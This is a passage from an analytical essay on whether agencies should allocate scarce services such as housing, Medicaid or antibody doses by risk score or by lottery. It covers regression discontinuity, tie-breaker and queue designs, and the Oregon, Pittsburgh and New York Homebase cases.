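Jain and colleagues go further and suggest that the loss may sometimes not be real, because agencies are too uncertain about who has the strongest claim. Their Swiss results do not support the strongest version of this idea. When they compared the selections with real outcomes, drawing lots usually lowered precision, though only by a fraction of a point.

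A more important limitation is that all these studies count the people at risk or in need who receive a place, not the bad outcomes the service prevents. Wilder and Welle repeated their simulations with effects that were weaker, stronger, the same for almost everyone, or largest for people at middling risk. The sample size each rule needed, relative to a standard trial, hardly changed. But they still measured targeting utility by predicted risk, so these checks don't show how much benefit an agency would lose by randomising.

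That loss could be larger or smaller than the loss of targeting. The earlier illustrative rule gives 21 places to people at a risk of 0.8, six to people at 0.5 and three to people at 0.2, and keeps 85 per cent of the utility of ranking. If the service helps only people at 0.8, the rule prevents 30 per cent fewer bad outcomes than ranking, because it serves 21 of them instead of 30. If the service lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, the rule prevents as many bad outcomes as ranking. If the service lowers risk by ten percentage points for people at 0.5 and by six for everyone else, ranking prevents 1.8 bad outcomes on average and the rule prevents about 2.0. In that case randomising does more good than ranking, even without counting the benefit of learning from the results.

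The last two possibilities are realistic. Liu and colleagues discuss a study of American unemployment services in which the predicted length of a person's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In a programme like that, a random draw would reduce the total benefit only a little, though an agency that wants to help the worst off for their own sake would still count using a draw as a loss.

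Many real programmes are also more selective than those in these simulations. The smallest share served was 15 per cent in Wilder and Welle's study and 10 per cent in Jain and colleagues'. The most effective Swiss programmes had room for fewer than 5 per cent of jobseekers, and the hospital automatically enrolled only patients with risk scores in the top 3 per cent. With so few places, a lottery that includes most applicants would lose much more targeting than the estimates for a quarter or a half of applicants suggest.

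Finally, a small average loss can include large losses for individuals. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers apply for 250 places, and the agency allocates half of the places by lottery among applicants near the cutoff. If precision falls by 0.8 points, as it did in the Swiss data, the agency reaches only two fewer people headed for long-term unemployment. But about 60 people who would have had a place under ranking go without, and about 60 others take their places. The totals barely change because the two groups face similar risks. Someone who would have found work through the programme but instead stays unemployed for a year loses as much as they would under any other rule.

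## Whether the same evidence can be had without a lottery for the service

If an agency could learn whether its service works while still ranking people by risk, it would not have to give up any targeting. Researchers often try to do this by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. On a waiting list, they can also compare people who applied at luckier and unluckier times. Other designs keep the ranking for most applicants and use chance only where doing so sacrifices little targeting.

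### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Regression discontinuity, the method behind the Wisconsin dropout study, compares people whose scores fall just above and just below a cutoff. They are alike in most respects, but only those on one side get a place. Suppose thousands of people apply for a service, their risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agency serves everyone above 0.7. As before, the service cuts each person's risk by a quarter. About 70 per cent of people just below the cutoff have the bad outcome, compared with about 52.5 per cent of those just above it. The gap of 17.5 percentage points is the effect of the service at that level of risk.

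Few people have a risk of almost exactly 0.7, so a researcher has to include people further away, and comparing simple averages would then mislead. Within ten points of the cutoff, the average risk is 0.65 below it and 0.75 above it. The expected rates are 65 per cent without the service and about 56 per cent with it, which makes the effect look half as large as it is. The researcher therefore fits one line to the outcomes of people below the cutoff and another to the outcomes of people above it, extends both lines to the cutoff, and measures the gap there:

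effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓t) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑t) E[Y | X = x].

Here X is the score, t is the cutoff, and the arrows mean that the score approaches the cutoff from above and from below. In the example, the result is 0.525 − 0.7 = −0.175.

The method assumes that outcomes would change smoothly across the cutoff if nobody received the service. People can influence their scores without breaking this assumption, as long as they cannot control them exactly. A student who studies harder still does not know whether she will end up just above or just below the pass mark. But if a caseworker knows the cutoff and adds a point for the applicants she worries about most, the group just above it will contain disproportionately many vulnerable people.

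The result applies only to people at the cutoff. In the example, the service lowers a risk of 0.9 by 22.5 percentage points and a risk of 0.3 by 7.5, but the comparison at 0.7 measures neither effect. This may not matter to an agency that wants to add a few places, because the new places would go to people near the cutoff. But an agency considering closing the programme needs to know what it does for everyone it serves.

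Regression discontinuity has a good record at the cutoff itself. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found that the advanced statistical techniques of the time mostly failed to reproduce the results of a randomised trial of job training. *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a later comparison with randomised trials across 15 studies and concludes that regression discontinuity does very well.

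### Why it needs so many people

Using Allegheny County's data, Wilder and Welle estimated that regression discontinuity needs 4 to 10 times as many people as a randomised trial. In the invented case of 100 applicants for 30 places, a standard trial needed about 520 applicants, so regression discontinuity would need 2,080 to 5,200 if the same multiples applied. The rule that kept 95 per cent of the utility of ranking needed 2,170.

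A study that allocates places by score needs more people than a randomised trial, partly because only people with high scores get the service, which makes it hard to tell whether the score or the service explains a difference in outcomes. If half the applicants get a place and straight lines describe well how outcomes vary with the score, the study needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many people as a trial, where r is the correlation between a person's score and whether they get the service. The multiple is 4 for evenly spread scores (r² = 0.75) and about 2.75 for scores that follow a bell curve (r² ≈ 0.64).

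A straight line rarely fits the whole range of scores, so researchers leave out people far from the cutoff. If a study with evenly spread scores could use only 40 per cent of its records, it would need 10 times as many people as an equally precise randomised trial, rather than 4 times as many.

A wide window includes more people, which reduces random error, but it increases the bias because a straight line fitted to a curved pattern gives the wrong value at the cutoff. Wilder and Welle chose the window with a standard method that accepts some bias to minimise the total error. They then ignored the bias when they calculated the sample sizes. This favours regression discontinuity, because a researcher who wanted to remove most of the bias would need a narrower window and therefore more people. Their randomised rules avoid this problem because the agency knows everyone's chance of a place.

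They also warn that the multiples compare methods that estimate different effects, since a trial estimates the average effect and regression discontinuity estimates the effect at the cutoff.

Regression discontinuity works on past records, so an agency with a fixed cutoff and ten years of files may already have a large sample, perhaps 5,000 cases, which it can analyse without turning anyone away. It would make sense to do this before proposing a lottery. This would be harder in Allegheny County, because its housing score has only ten levels, which leaves few distinct values near any cutoff for fitting a line.

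### When the cutoff changes what people do

A cutoff can also affect people through the effort they make to reach it. In *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) reanalysed an experiment in Malawi that randomly offered some students a chance to win a scholarship. Students with the offer received about $9.70 if they scored in the top 15 per cent on an exam in June 2015. GDP per head in Malawi was about $363 a year.

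The standard analysis, regression discontinuity, suggested that receiving the money raised test scores the following March. But Imai and colleagues estimate that the offer itself lowered the scores of students near the cutoff by more than twice as much, perhaps because such a demanding target discouraged them. The overall effect was therefore negative, although the standard analysis made the programme look worthwhile. Their estimate depends on an assumption about how students' rankings with and without the offer are related, and running an experiment could not ensure that this assumption held.

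This is probably a smaller problem for risk scores, since most applicants do not know the cutoff and have little control over their records. It could matter if people learned that a shelter stay raises their priority for housing. A lottery for places would not reveal such a response either, because winners and losers all applied under the same rules. To detect it, an agency would have to randomise the rules themselves, as the Malawi experiment did.

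### Drawing lots in a band around the cutoff

A tie-breaker design gives the service to everyone well above the cutoff and nobody well below it, and draws lots for people in between. It resembles Jain and colleagues' partial lottery, but its purpose is to produce evidence. Owen and Varian (2018) wrote *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* with customer rewards and scholarships in mind. They also mention an experiment in Lanarkshire, Scotland, that tested whether daily milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most, which badly damaged the evidence. A tie-breaker design might have been a good compromise.

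Owen and Varian calculate what a wider band buys when half the applicants get a place, scores are evenly spread and straight lines describe the outcomes. If Δ is the share of applicants in the draw, the design is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as regression discontinuity, meaning that it needs that many times fewer people for an equally precise estimate. If the benefit rises steadily with the score, the draw gives up a share Δ² of the advantage that ranking has over an equal lottery.

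| Share of applicants in the draw | Advantage of ranking lost | People needed, compared with a full trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (regression discontinuity) | 0% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 4% | 3.2 times |
| 33% | 11% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 25% | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 56% | 1.2 times |
| 100% (full trial) | 100% | 1.0 times |

The required sample falls fastest when the first small part of the advantage is given up. Giving up 4 per cent reduces the sample by about a fifth, while raising the share given up from 56 to 100 per cent reduces it by only about a seventh.

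Owen and Varian also derive the best width for the band, Δ = √(1 − β/λ), where β measures how steeply the benefit rises with the score and λ measures how much the agency values precise evidence. When β is half of λ, the draw should cover 71 per cent of applicants. When β is as large as λ, the agency should not draw lots. In practice nobody knows λ, so they suggest choosing the narrowest band that gives acceptable precision.

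The gain is similar when places are scarcer. If only 15 per cent of people can get the service, an agency could serve the top tenth and choose half of the next tenth by lottery. This design is 1.62 times as efficient as regression discontinuity for measuring how the effect changes with the score.

These figures depend on the assumption that the lines are straight. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, drop that assumption and find that regression discontinuity needs about 2.8 times as many people as a tie-breaker to estimate the effect at the cutoff equally well. Under regression discontinuity, each line stops at the cutoff, and a line is least reliable at its end. In a tie-breaker, people with and without the service appear on both sides of the cutoff, so both lines run through it. The draw also lets the agency estimate the effect at every score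 inside the band, although it still has to guess the effect outside it.

Wilder and Welle's rules give everyone some chance of a place, and that chance follows an S-shaped curve. Owen and Varian find that such sliding scales offer no advantage over chances of 0, one half and 1 when half the applicants get a place. The results differ because Owen and Varian assume that a straight line describes the people whom the agency always or never serves. An agency that does not make this assumption needs to give everyone some chance of being served and some chance of not being served.

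### Breaking ties in Kentucky

In the 1990s, Kentucky used a lottery only to break ties, with almost no loss of targeting. The state gave each person claiming unemployment benefit a score from 1 to 20, with higher scores for those likely to claim for longest, and required the highest scorers to use job-search and training services. Each week, local offices worked down the list until their places ran out. If seven places remained for ten people with a score of 11, the office drew lots to decide which seven had to take part.

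Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, compared 1,236 people selected by these draws with 745 who were not. The requirement to use the services reduced people's time on benefit by about 2.2 weeks and raised their later earnings by about $1,050. Many people stopped claiming when they received the letter about the services, before using any of them.

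The score at which places ran out varied from 6 to 19 between offices and weeks, so Black and colleagues could check whether the effect was larger at higher scores. They found little sign that it was, a result that regression discontinuity at one fixed cutoff could not have produced.

Ties like these provide little evidence when places are plentiful. The economy was strong and offices often had room for everyone, so only 286 groups needed a draw. The 1,236 people selected by draw were about 2.6 per cent of everyone who had to take part. Losing this draw also meant escaping an obligation, which is easier to accept than missing out on a home.

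### What a waiting list can reveal

The priority queues that Lee and colleagues study have no fixed cutoff. Whether someone gets a place depends on their queue, when they apply, how many places come free and who else is waiting.

This can create a natural experiment. Suppose two people with the same records join the same queue. One applies when there are many vacancies and gets a home, while the other applies when there are few and is still waiting when the study ends. If the timing of applications is unrelated to how people would fare, which of the two got a home was a matter of luck, much as in a lottery. Lee and colleagues prove that an agency can then estimate the average effect of getting a place by comparing people with the same records who did and did not get one. Everyone compared must have had some chance of either result, which excludes people in queues that never get a vacancy.

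The comparison misleads if people apply when they are in trouble. Suppose everyone has the same records and housing has no effect. In a good year, 100 people apply, each with a risk of 0.4. In a recession, 200 people apply, each with a risk of 0.6. Each year has 50 places, and people who miss out do not reapply. Among the 100 people housed, 20 + 30 = 50 have the bad outcome, or 50 per cent. Among the 200 turned away, 20 + 90 = 110 do, or 55 per cent. Housing therefore appears to lower the risk by five percentage points.

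A researcher could correct the error in this example by comparing people within each year. But the same error could return if people in worse trouble applied earlier in the year and the records did not show how badly off they were.

### Drawing lots for a place in the queue

An agency that assigns applicants to queues by lot no longer has to rely on the timing of applications. The queue serves as an instrument, a chance factor that affects outcomes only by changing who gets the service.

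Suppose the 100 applicants in the invented case are split into a priority queue of 25 and an ordinary queue of 75. With 30 places, everyone in the priority queue gets one. That leaves five places for the ordinary queue, so each person in it has a 5/75 chance, or about 7 per cent.

| Risk | Chance of joining the priority queue | Overall chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 16% |
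| 0.2 | 2.5% | 9% |

On average, this reaches 20.4 people headed for a bad outcome, or 85 per cent of the number that ranking reaches.

Now take the 30 people with a risk of 0.8, and suppose again that the service cuts every risk by a quarter. Everyone in the priority queue gets a place, so 60 per cent of them have the bad outcome. In the ordinary queue only one in fifteen gets a place, so the rate is 78.7 per cent. The queues differ by 18.7 percentage points in outcomes and by 93.3 points in the chance of a place. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the service:

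0.187 ÷ 0.933 = 0.20.

This comparison includes everyone in each queue, whether or not they got a place. Among people with the same risk, those who applied during a recession are equally likely to be on either side of the comparison, so the timing of applications no longer distorts the result.

The estimate describes people who would get a place from the priority queue but not from the ordinary one. It leaves out those who applied at such a lucky time that they would have got a place from either. If the agency combines all three risk groups into one estimate, the method also gives some groups more weight than others. Each person's weight is

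θ(1 − θ)(α₁ − α₂)²,

where θ is their chance of joining the priority queue, and α₁ and α₂ are the chances of a place from the priority and ordinary queues. The weight is largest when the draw could easily go either way. In the example, people at 0.8 carry 63 per cent of the total weight, although they are only 30 per cent of applicants. The combined estimate is an effect of 16.5 percentage points, compared with a true average of 11.75.

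An agency could avoid this by estimating the effect for each risk group and weighting the average by group size. But for every 100 applicants, only one person with a risk of 0.2 would be expected to join the priority queue, so the estimate for that group would be very uncertain.

The method works best when the queue makes a large difference to the chance of a place. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people the study needs. An agency with a long priority queue and few vacancies would therefore learn slowly.

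In their test on 2,317 people's records, Lee and colleagues assumed that a housing place lowered everyone's risk of homelessness over the following six months by ten percentage points. The results therefore show how well the method could measure an effect, but provide no evidence that housing has one.

In a further test, they made the timing of applications depend on a hidden factor that also affected outcomes. They ran 10,000 simulations with two equal queues and places for half the people. The estimate based on the queue draw was right on average at every level of targeting. The estimate based on timing was badly biased when targeting was strong and the priority queue offered a low chance of a place. As that chance rose, the bias shrank, because the queue mattered more than the time of arrival. When the chance of a place was 99 per cent in the priority queue and 1 per cent in the other,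 the queue-based estimate was about as precise as the timing-based one.

The estimate is right only if the queue affects people solely through whether they eventually get a place. That could easily be false for housing, since someone who waits ten months may lose a job or become ill before moving in. The estimate would also be wrong if staff gave people in the priority queue extra help while they waited.

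In the example, the queue draw leaves between eight and nine of the 30 people with a risk of 0.8 without a place, compared with nine under the earlier rule that drew lots for the places directly. It therefore does little to answer the objection that a lottery for places would pass over people in greater need, although Lee and colleagues present it as a way round that objection. Someone who misses out on housing because a draw put them in the ordinary queue has much the same complaint as someone who lost a draw for the home itself. The queue draw does fit more easily into a system that already has queues.

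## How lotteries for public services have worked and been received

A lottery's success depends partly on whether the winners take up their places and whether the public accepts the draw. Oregon, New York City and a hospital system in Pittsburgh have each used lotteries to allocate a scarce service, and researchers have described in detail what happened.

### Oregon's Medicaid lottery

Oregon held its lottery to ration places in one of its Medicaid programmes, not to run an experiment. The programme covered adults below the poverty line who did not qualify for other public insurance. It had about 110,000 members in early 2002, but the state ran short of money and closed it to new members in 2004. By early 2008, membership had fallen to about 19,000 and the state could afford to add 10,000 people. The state expected far more to apply, so it asked the federal government for permission to choose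 applicants by lottery.

*The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) describes how the state ran its lottery. For five weeks, people could join the list by phone, fax, post, online or in person. The state asked them for very little information and checked none of it. A total of 89,824 people signed up, and the state selected 35,169 (39 per cent) in eight draws between March and September 2008. The draws took no account of health, so having untreated diabetes did not improve a person's chance of selection.

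Winning only gave people the right to apply for themselves and their households. About 60 per cent of winners applied, and the state found about half of these applicants ineligible, mostly because their incomes were too high. About 30 per cent of winners enrolled, which brought the number enrolled close to the 10,000 people the state could afford. Winners had 45 days to return the forms and could not apply later, so people who struggled with paperwork could lose their chance to enrol.

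Low enrolment also made the evaluation harder. Winning raised a person's chance of having insurance by only about 25 percentage points, so Finkelstein and colleagues had to divide the difference between winners and losers by 0.25 to estimate the effect of insurance itself, as in the earlier example of a draw for places in a queue. This makes the random error four times as large. The study therefore needed about 16 times as many people to be as precise as one in which every winner and no loser gets the service, which was possible because Oregon's list was long.

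The table shows the estimated effects of having insurance after about a year.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Any hospital admission | +2.1 | +30% |
| Any prescription drugs | +8.8 | +15% |
| Any outpatient visit | +21 | +35% |
| Any medical spending out of pocket | −20 | −35% |
| An unpaid medical bill sent to a debt collector | −6.4 | −25% |

People with insurance also rated their health as better. But in a separate survey, winners reported feeling healthier very soon after the draw, before they had used any more care, and this early improvement was about two-thirds as large as the later one. Part of the effect may therefore have been a general sense of well-being.

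In *The Oregon experiment*, Baicker, Taubman and Allen (2013) directly measured the health of 6,387 people who had won the lottery and 5,842 who had not, about two years after it took place. Insurance lowered the share who screened positive for depression by 9.15 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 16.7) and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical costs. More people were diagnosed with diabetes and received care for it, but the measures of physical health, which included blood pressure and cholesterol, did not improve significantly.

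The fall in depression is more convincing because treatment changed too. *The Effect of Medicaid on Management of Depression* reports that insurance reduced untreated depression by more than 60 per cent. The physical results are harder to interpret because two years may be too short for better care to change a chronic illness, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small improvement.

The Oregon lottery has also provided a check on studies that did not randomise, several of which had estimated that Medicaid reduces crime. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime* (Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, 2024) used the lottery and found no significant effect on criminal charges or convictions, even among people with earlier convictions. Its confidence intervals ruled out most of the earlier estimates. Other states and groups may differ from Oregon's applicants, but the disagreement is a reason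 for caution about replacing a lottery with more sophisticated analysis of existing records.

### A weighted lottery in Pittsburgh

In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 doses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab, an antibody drug meant to prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. More than 200,000 of the system's patients might have qualified. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, explain how a committee designed a lottery in two weeks.

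The committee rejected serving people in the order they came forward and relying on doctors to refer patients, because both would probably have widened existing inequalities. Instead, staff searched medical records for everyone eligible and narrowed the list to the 10,834 people with the most severely weakened immune systems. Each person got one entry in the draw, or two if they lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, which the committee defined as one that scored at least 80 out of 100 on an index of poverty, education, employment and housing quality. Homeless people also got two entries, because the committee counted them as living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood.

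The weights therefore depended on where people lived, not on individual risk scores. The committee reasoned that people in these neighbourhoods were more likely to catch the virus, because more of them lived in crowded homes and could not work from home. It also hoped to reduce racial disparities, which it could not do directly because state guidelines ruled out considering race.

Second entries for 1,800 people brought the total to 12,634. People with one entry had about a 3.6 per cent chance of a dose, and those with two had about 7.1 per cent. If everyone had had an equal chance, it would have been 4.2 per cent.

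| Group | Eligible | Offers expected in an equal lottery | Offers made | Doses received | Share of eligible people who received a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 1,800 | 75 | 131 | 36 | 2.0% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 9,034 | 375 | 319 | 89 | 1.0% |
| Black patients | 767 | 32 | 41 | 3 | 0.4% |
| White patients | 9,822 | 408 | 402 | 118 | 1.2% |

The second entry helped people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, as the committee had intended. They were twice as likely to receive the drug because they got more offers and took them up at about the same rate as everyone else.

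The weighting did much less for Black patients. About 45 per cent of eligible Black patients lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, compared with 14 per cent of White patients, so the weights raised the number of offers to Black patients by about nine. But only three of the 41 Black patients who got an offer received a dose. At that rate, nine extra offers lead to less than one extra dose. Staff reached a smaller share of Black patients by phone, fewer of those they reached agreed, and more had become ineligible, for instance because they had caught COVID-19. Three is a very small number, but the gap between Black and White patients was too large to put down to chance.

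Take-up was low in every group. Of the 450 people with an offer, 125 received the drug, 181 declined, 86 did not answer repeated calls and 46 turned out to be ineligible. The remaining 12 went without the drug for other reasons, such as changing their minds. The hospital system had opened 22 clinics, arranged transport for some patients and written plain-language explanations for staff to read out. But the callers were not the patients' own doctors, the drug had only emergency authorisation, and many people worried about the fee for the injection. People are also less willing to accept a preventive drug than a treatment for an illness they already have.

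Ranking by risk has a similar problem, since some of Allegheny County's highest-scoring applicants turn housing down or cannot be found. An agency that weights a lottery to help a particular group therefore needs to count who receives the service as well as who wins.

The lottery was also unusually easy to justify to the losers. New doses arrived about every two weeks, and the hospitals held a new draw each time among those who had not yet received one. By the time they ended the lottery, in February 2022, everyone in the most vulnerable group had received an offer, so for that group the draw decided only how long people waited. McCreary and colleagues counted offers and doses, not infections, so their study shows that a large hospital system can run a weighted lottery quickly, but not whether the lottery prevented more illness than another method would have.

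According to *Breaking Barriers*, Massachusetts issued guidance telling hospitals with too few antibody treatments to hold a lottery and set aside 20 per cent of the doses for vulnerable groups. If Pittsburgh had set aside 90 of its 450 doses for disadvantaged neighbourhoods and allocated the rest through a lottery open to everyone, people in those neighbourhoods would have received about 150 offers instead of 131. Unlike extra lottery entries, a set-aside guarantees a minimum number of places.

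### New York's Homebase trial

Homebase is a New York City programme for families about to lose their homes. It helps them deal with landlords, claim benefits and find work, and sometimes pays off rent arrears. In 2010 it cost $20 million a year and served about 7,000 households. The city often pointed out that more than 90 per cent of the families Homebase helped stayed out of homeless shelters. But the city's homeless services commissioner, Seth Diamond, said this did not show how many would have gone to a shelter without the programme, according to WNYC's *Council Members Call Homeless Experiment Unethical*.

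The city commissioned a randomised trial to evaluate Homebase. *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* (Rolston, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that staff enrolled 415 eligible households between June and September 2010. Of these, 208 were randomly assigned to Homebase and 207 to a control group. Control families could not use Homebase for two years, but received a list of other organisations that might help.

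The trial caused an outcry when it became public that autumn. The ABA Journal reported that the Manhattan borough president, Scott Stringer, called for an immediate halt and said the city should not be "making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable". Markee (2010), writing for the Coalition for the Homeless, a New York advocacy group, reported that the head of a national homelessness charity called the trial "reprehensible". Legal Services NYC's *LSNYC Bronx Client and Attorney Featured in Times Homebase Article* quotes a newspaper report that advocates could not see why the city needed to test a programme it had just described as "highly successful".

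Critics also doubted that families had freely agreed to take part. A family that refused to join the trial could not use Homebase either. Rolston and colleagues say this exclusion lasted for the enrolment period, while WNYC reported that it was two years in the consent form. At a council hearing, councilman Stephen Levin told Rolston that "of course you're going to sign it". Rolston replied that any other arrangement would have damaged the study. If families could have refused and still received help, those who most wanted it would have had good reason to refuse.

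The city's main defence was that Homebase ran out of money every year, so it already turned many people away. This is Campbell's argument that a shortage makes randomising acceptable. The argument holds only if the help withheld from the control group went to other families. Even then, it does not address the objection of a family in the control group that would have received help in an ordinary year.

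Rolston and colleagues followed the 295 families with children for 27 months. Of the families with access to Homebase, 8.0 per cent spent at least one night in a shelter, compared with 14.5 per cent of the control group. Families with access spent an average of 9.6 nights in shelters, compared with 32.2 for the control group, a difference of 22.6 nights (90 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 41.7).

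These results support Diamond's doubts about the city's success rate. About 92 per cent of families with access to Homebase stayed out of shelters, but so did more than 85 per cent of families without it. Most of the families the city counted as successes would probably have avoided a shelter anyway.

Homebase seemed to barely pay for itself. A night in a shelter cost the city about $105, so 22.6 fewer nights saved $2,375 per family. The programme cost $2,235 per family, leaving a saving of $140. The confidence interval for the number of nights implies a range from a loss of about $1,900 per family to a saving of about $2,100.

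The estimate of nights saved also depends heavily on four families in the control group, who spent between 573 and 763 nights each in shelters and account for at least half of that group's average. Rolston and colleagues could not explain how Homebase would prevent such long stays, since it offers nothing to families once they enter a shelter. An earlier study that compared neighbourhoods instead of individual families found that Homebase reduced entries to shelters but did not shorten stays. The evidence that Homebase keeps some families out of shelters is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many nights it saves.

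The Coalition for the Homeless argued in *Bloomberg Officials Tout Meager Findings of Prevention Study* that 22.6 nights was very little when the average family in a shelter stayed for 13 months, and that the city would save more by paying for permanent housing. The comparison with 13 months is misleading, because the 22.6 nights are an average over all the families in the trial, most of whom would never have entered a shelter. The group was right that the $140 left out the cost of the study, which it put at nearly $600,000.

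If the trial's control group had received the same help, about nine fewer of its 145 families would have spent time in a shelter. Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that researchers owe participants a rigorous design because field experiments affect them directly. The Homebase researchers chose their main outcome and methods in advance, but with so few families, the trial was always likely to leave costs very uncertain.

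The city has continued to fund Homebase and by 2024 had spent about $1 billion on it, adjusted for inflation, according to ICPH (2024), a research organisation that studies family homelessness. The trial cost less than a thousandth of that.

The trial also showed how badly staff predicted who needed help. Case managers were certain that a quarter of the families would enter a shelter and thought another quarter very likely to. In the control group, only about one family in seven did. In July 2012, the city began choosing families with a short screening model instead, which its developers estimated would prevent 26 per cent more shelter entries. That estimate assumes that Homebase helps families at high predicted risk at least as well as others. Rolston and colleagues compared many subgroups and found only one significant difference, which they attributed to chance. With 295 families, the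 trial was too small to show whether those at highest risk benefit most.

In New York, 134 of the 150 families with children assigned to Homebase used it, whereas fewer than a third of the winners in Oregon and Pittsburgh used what they were offered. New York drew lots only among people who had asked for help and whom staff had already found eligible. Holding the draw after these steps gives an agency more precise evidence from the same number of people, but its staff must then refuse people who have come to them in trouble. Oregon's losers missed only the chance of something new, because they had signed up for a programme that had been closed for years.

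### Partial lotteries for research grants

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the use of partial lotteries in research funding to New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019, and several other funders have done so since. Most reject proposals below a minimum standard and then draw lots among the rest, so an outstanding proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed. The Swiss funder instead estimates a range for the quality of each proposal and holds a draw only among those whose range includes the funding line.

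Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder trusts its statistical model of quality, choosing proposals directly always does at least as well on average as a lottery. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify a lottery. They argue that a lottery is useful when a funder can say which proposals might be better than others but cannot assign probabilities to those possibilities. Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of funding so that the funder supports as many of the best proposals as possible under the least favourable true ranking. It never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose range of possible quality is entirely higher.

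Like Jain and colleagues' partial lottery, research funders' lotteries create new cutoffs at the edges of the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes a funder with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal is certain to win, and two others each have a one-in-two chance of the second award. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two fall to one in three. In records from the Swiss funder and two large machine-learning conferences, a one-point change in one review could change a candidate's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

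Their remedy is to make the chance rise in a straight line with the score:

p = w × score + b, with p limited to between 0 and 1.

The slope w determines how much a small change in the score changes a person's chance, and the funder sets b so that the chances add up to the number of places. In the invented example of 100 applicants for 30 places, a slope of 2 would give people with risks of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 chances of 80, 20 and 0 per cent. An error of 0.01 in someone's score would then change their chance by at most about two percentage points. A slope of 0.5 would give chances of 46.5, 31.5 and 16.5 per cent, close to those in the full weighted lottery. The steeper slope reaches more people in need but leaves those at 0.2 with no chance.

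### What people think of random choice

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) note that surveys have found most scientists with doctorates support some use of lotteries in grant funding. Members of the public are less keen on lotteries when a machine-learning model is involved. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) told people recruited online about two equally accurate models that made different predictions about the same person, and asked what should happen next. The options were to keep the original model, train a more complex one, let a human expert decide, choose at random, or automatically give the person either the good outcome or the bad one.

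Participants preferred a human expert and liked random choice least, although Jain and colleagues recommend drawing lots in exactly these cases. But participants also strongly opposed using a single model and ignoring the disagreement between models, which is what an agency does when it ranks people by one risk score.

The survey is weaker evidence about scarce services. Its options included giving the good outcome to everyone whose case was uncertain, which an agency with 30 places for 100 people cannot do. Experts are also less reliable than participants may have assumed, as the Homebase case managers' predictions show. Opinions varied with the stakes and with whether the decision involved a reward or a punishment, so people might judge a lottery for housing differently.

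In 2019 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues reported that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes this finding, which Meyer calls the "A/B illusion". The objection is puzzling because everyone in such an experiment gets a policy that the objector finds acceptable. People may object because they assume someone in charge already knows which policy is better.

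Later researchers disagreed about how general this reaction is. Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six new versions of it, and concluded that aversion to experiments was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition reproduced the original result perfectly. The new versions changed several things at once, for example by asking six questions about each hospital instead of one. The reaction therefore seems real in the situation where Meyer found it, but it may depend on how researchers describe the experiment and what they ask.

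The Homebase protests are not a clear example of this illusion. Critics compared getting the programme's help with not getting it, and most of them thought the help worked. Their objection resembles Ravallion's complaint about passing over people known to need help more than a dislike of experiments in general.

Officials may avoid lotteries whatever the public thinks. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce a programme everywhere, even when its effects were uncertain, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it. Politicians wanted to show they could act, and worried that voters would not accept randomisation. Both pressures were stronger in a crisis, when agencies often know least about what will work.

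### Legal limits

American law leaves governments some room to experiment with welfare. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), welfare recipients challenged New York's plan to test new work requirements in selected districts. A federal appeals court allowed the experiments, rejecting the claim that treating people in those districts differently denied them equal protection. It reasoned that a state may reasonably test a reform in some places before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere. The case concerned differences between districts, not lots drawn among individuals, so it supports lotteries only indirectly.

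The rules of a particular programme often matter more. Oregon needed federal permission for its draw, which covered only the programme with limited places. The state first checked whether each applicant qualified for its other Medicaid programme, which served children, pregnant women and disabled people, among others, because people with a legal right to a benefit do not have to win it in a lottery. Homelessness agencies that receive federal funding must put the most vulnerable people first. Drawing lots among applicants with equal scores would easily fit that rule, but a lottery that sometimes passed over the highest scorers might not.

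The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same rules could therefore apply to an agency that follows a risk score closely, even if an official approves each case.

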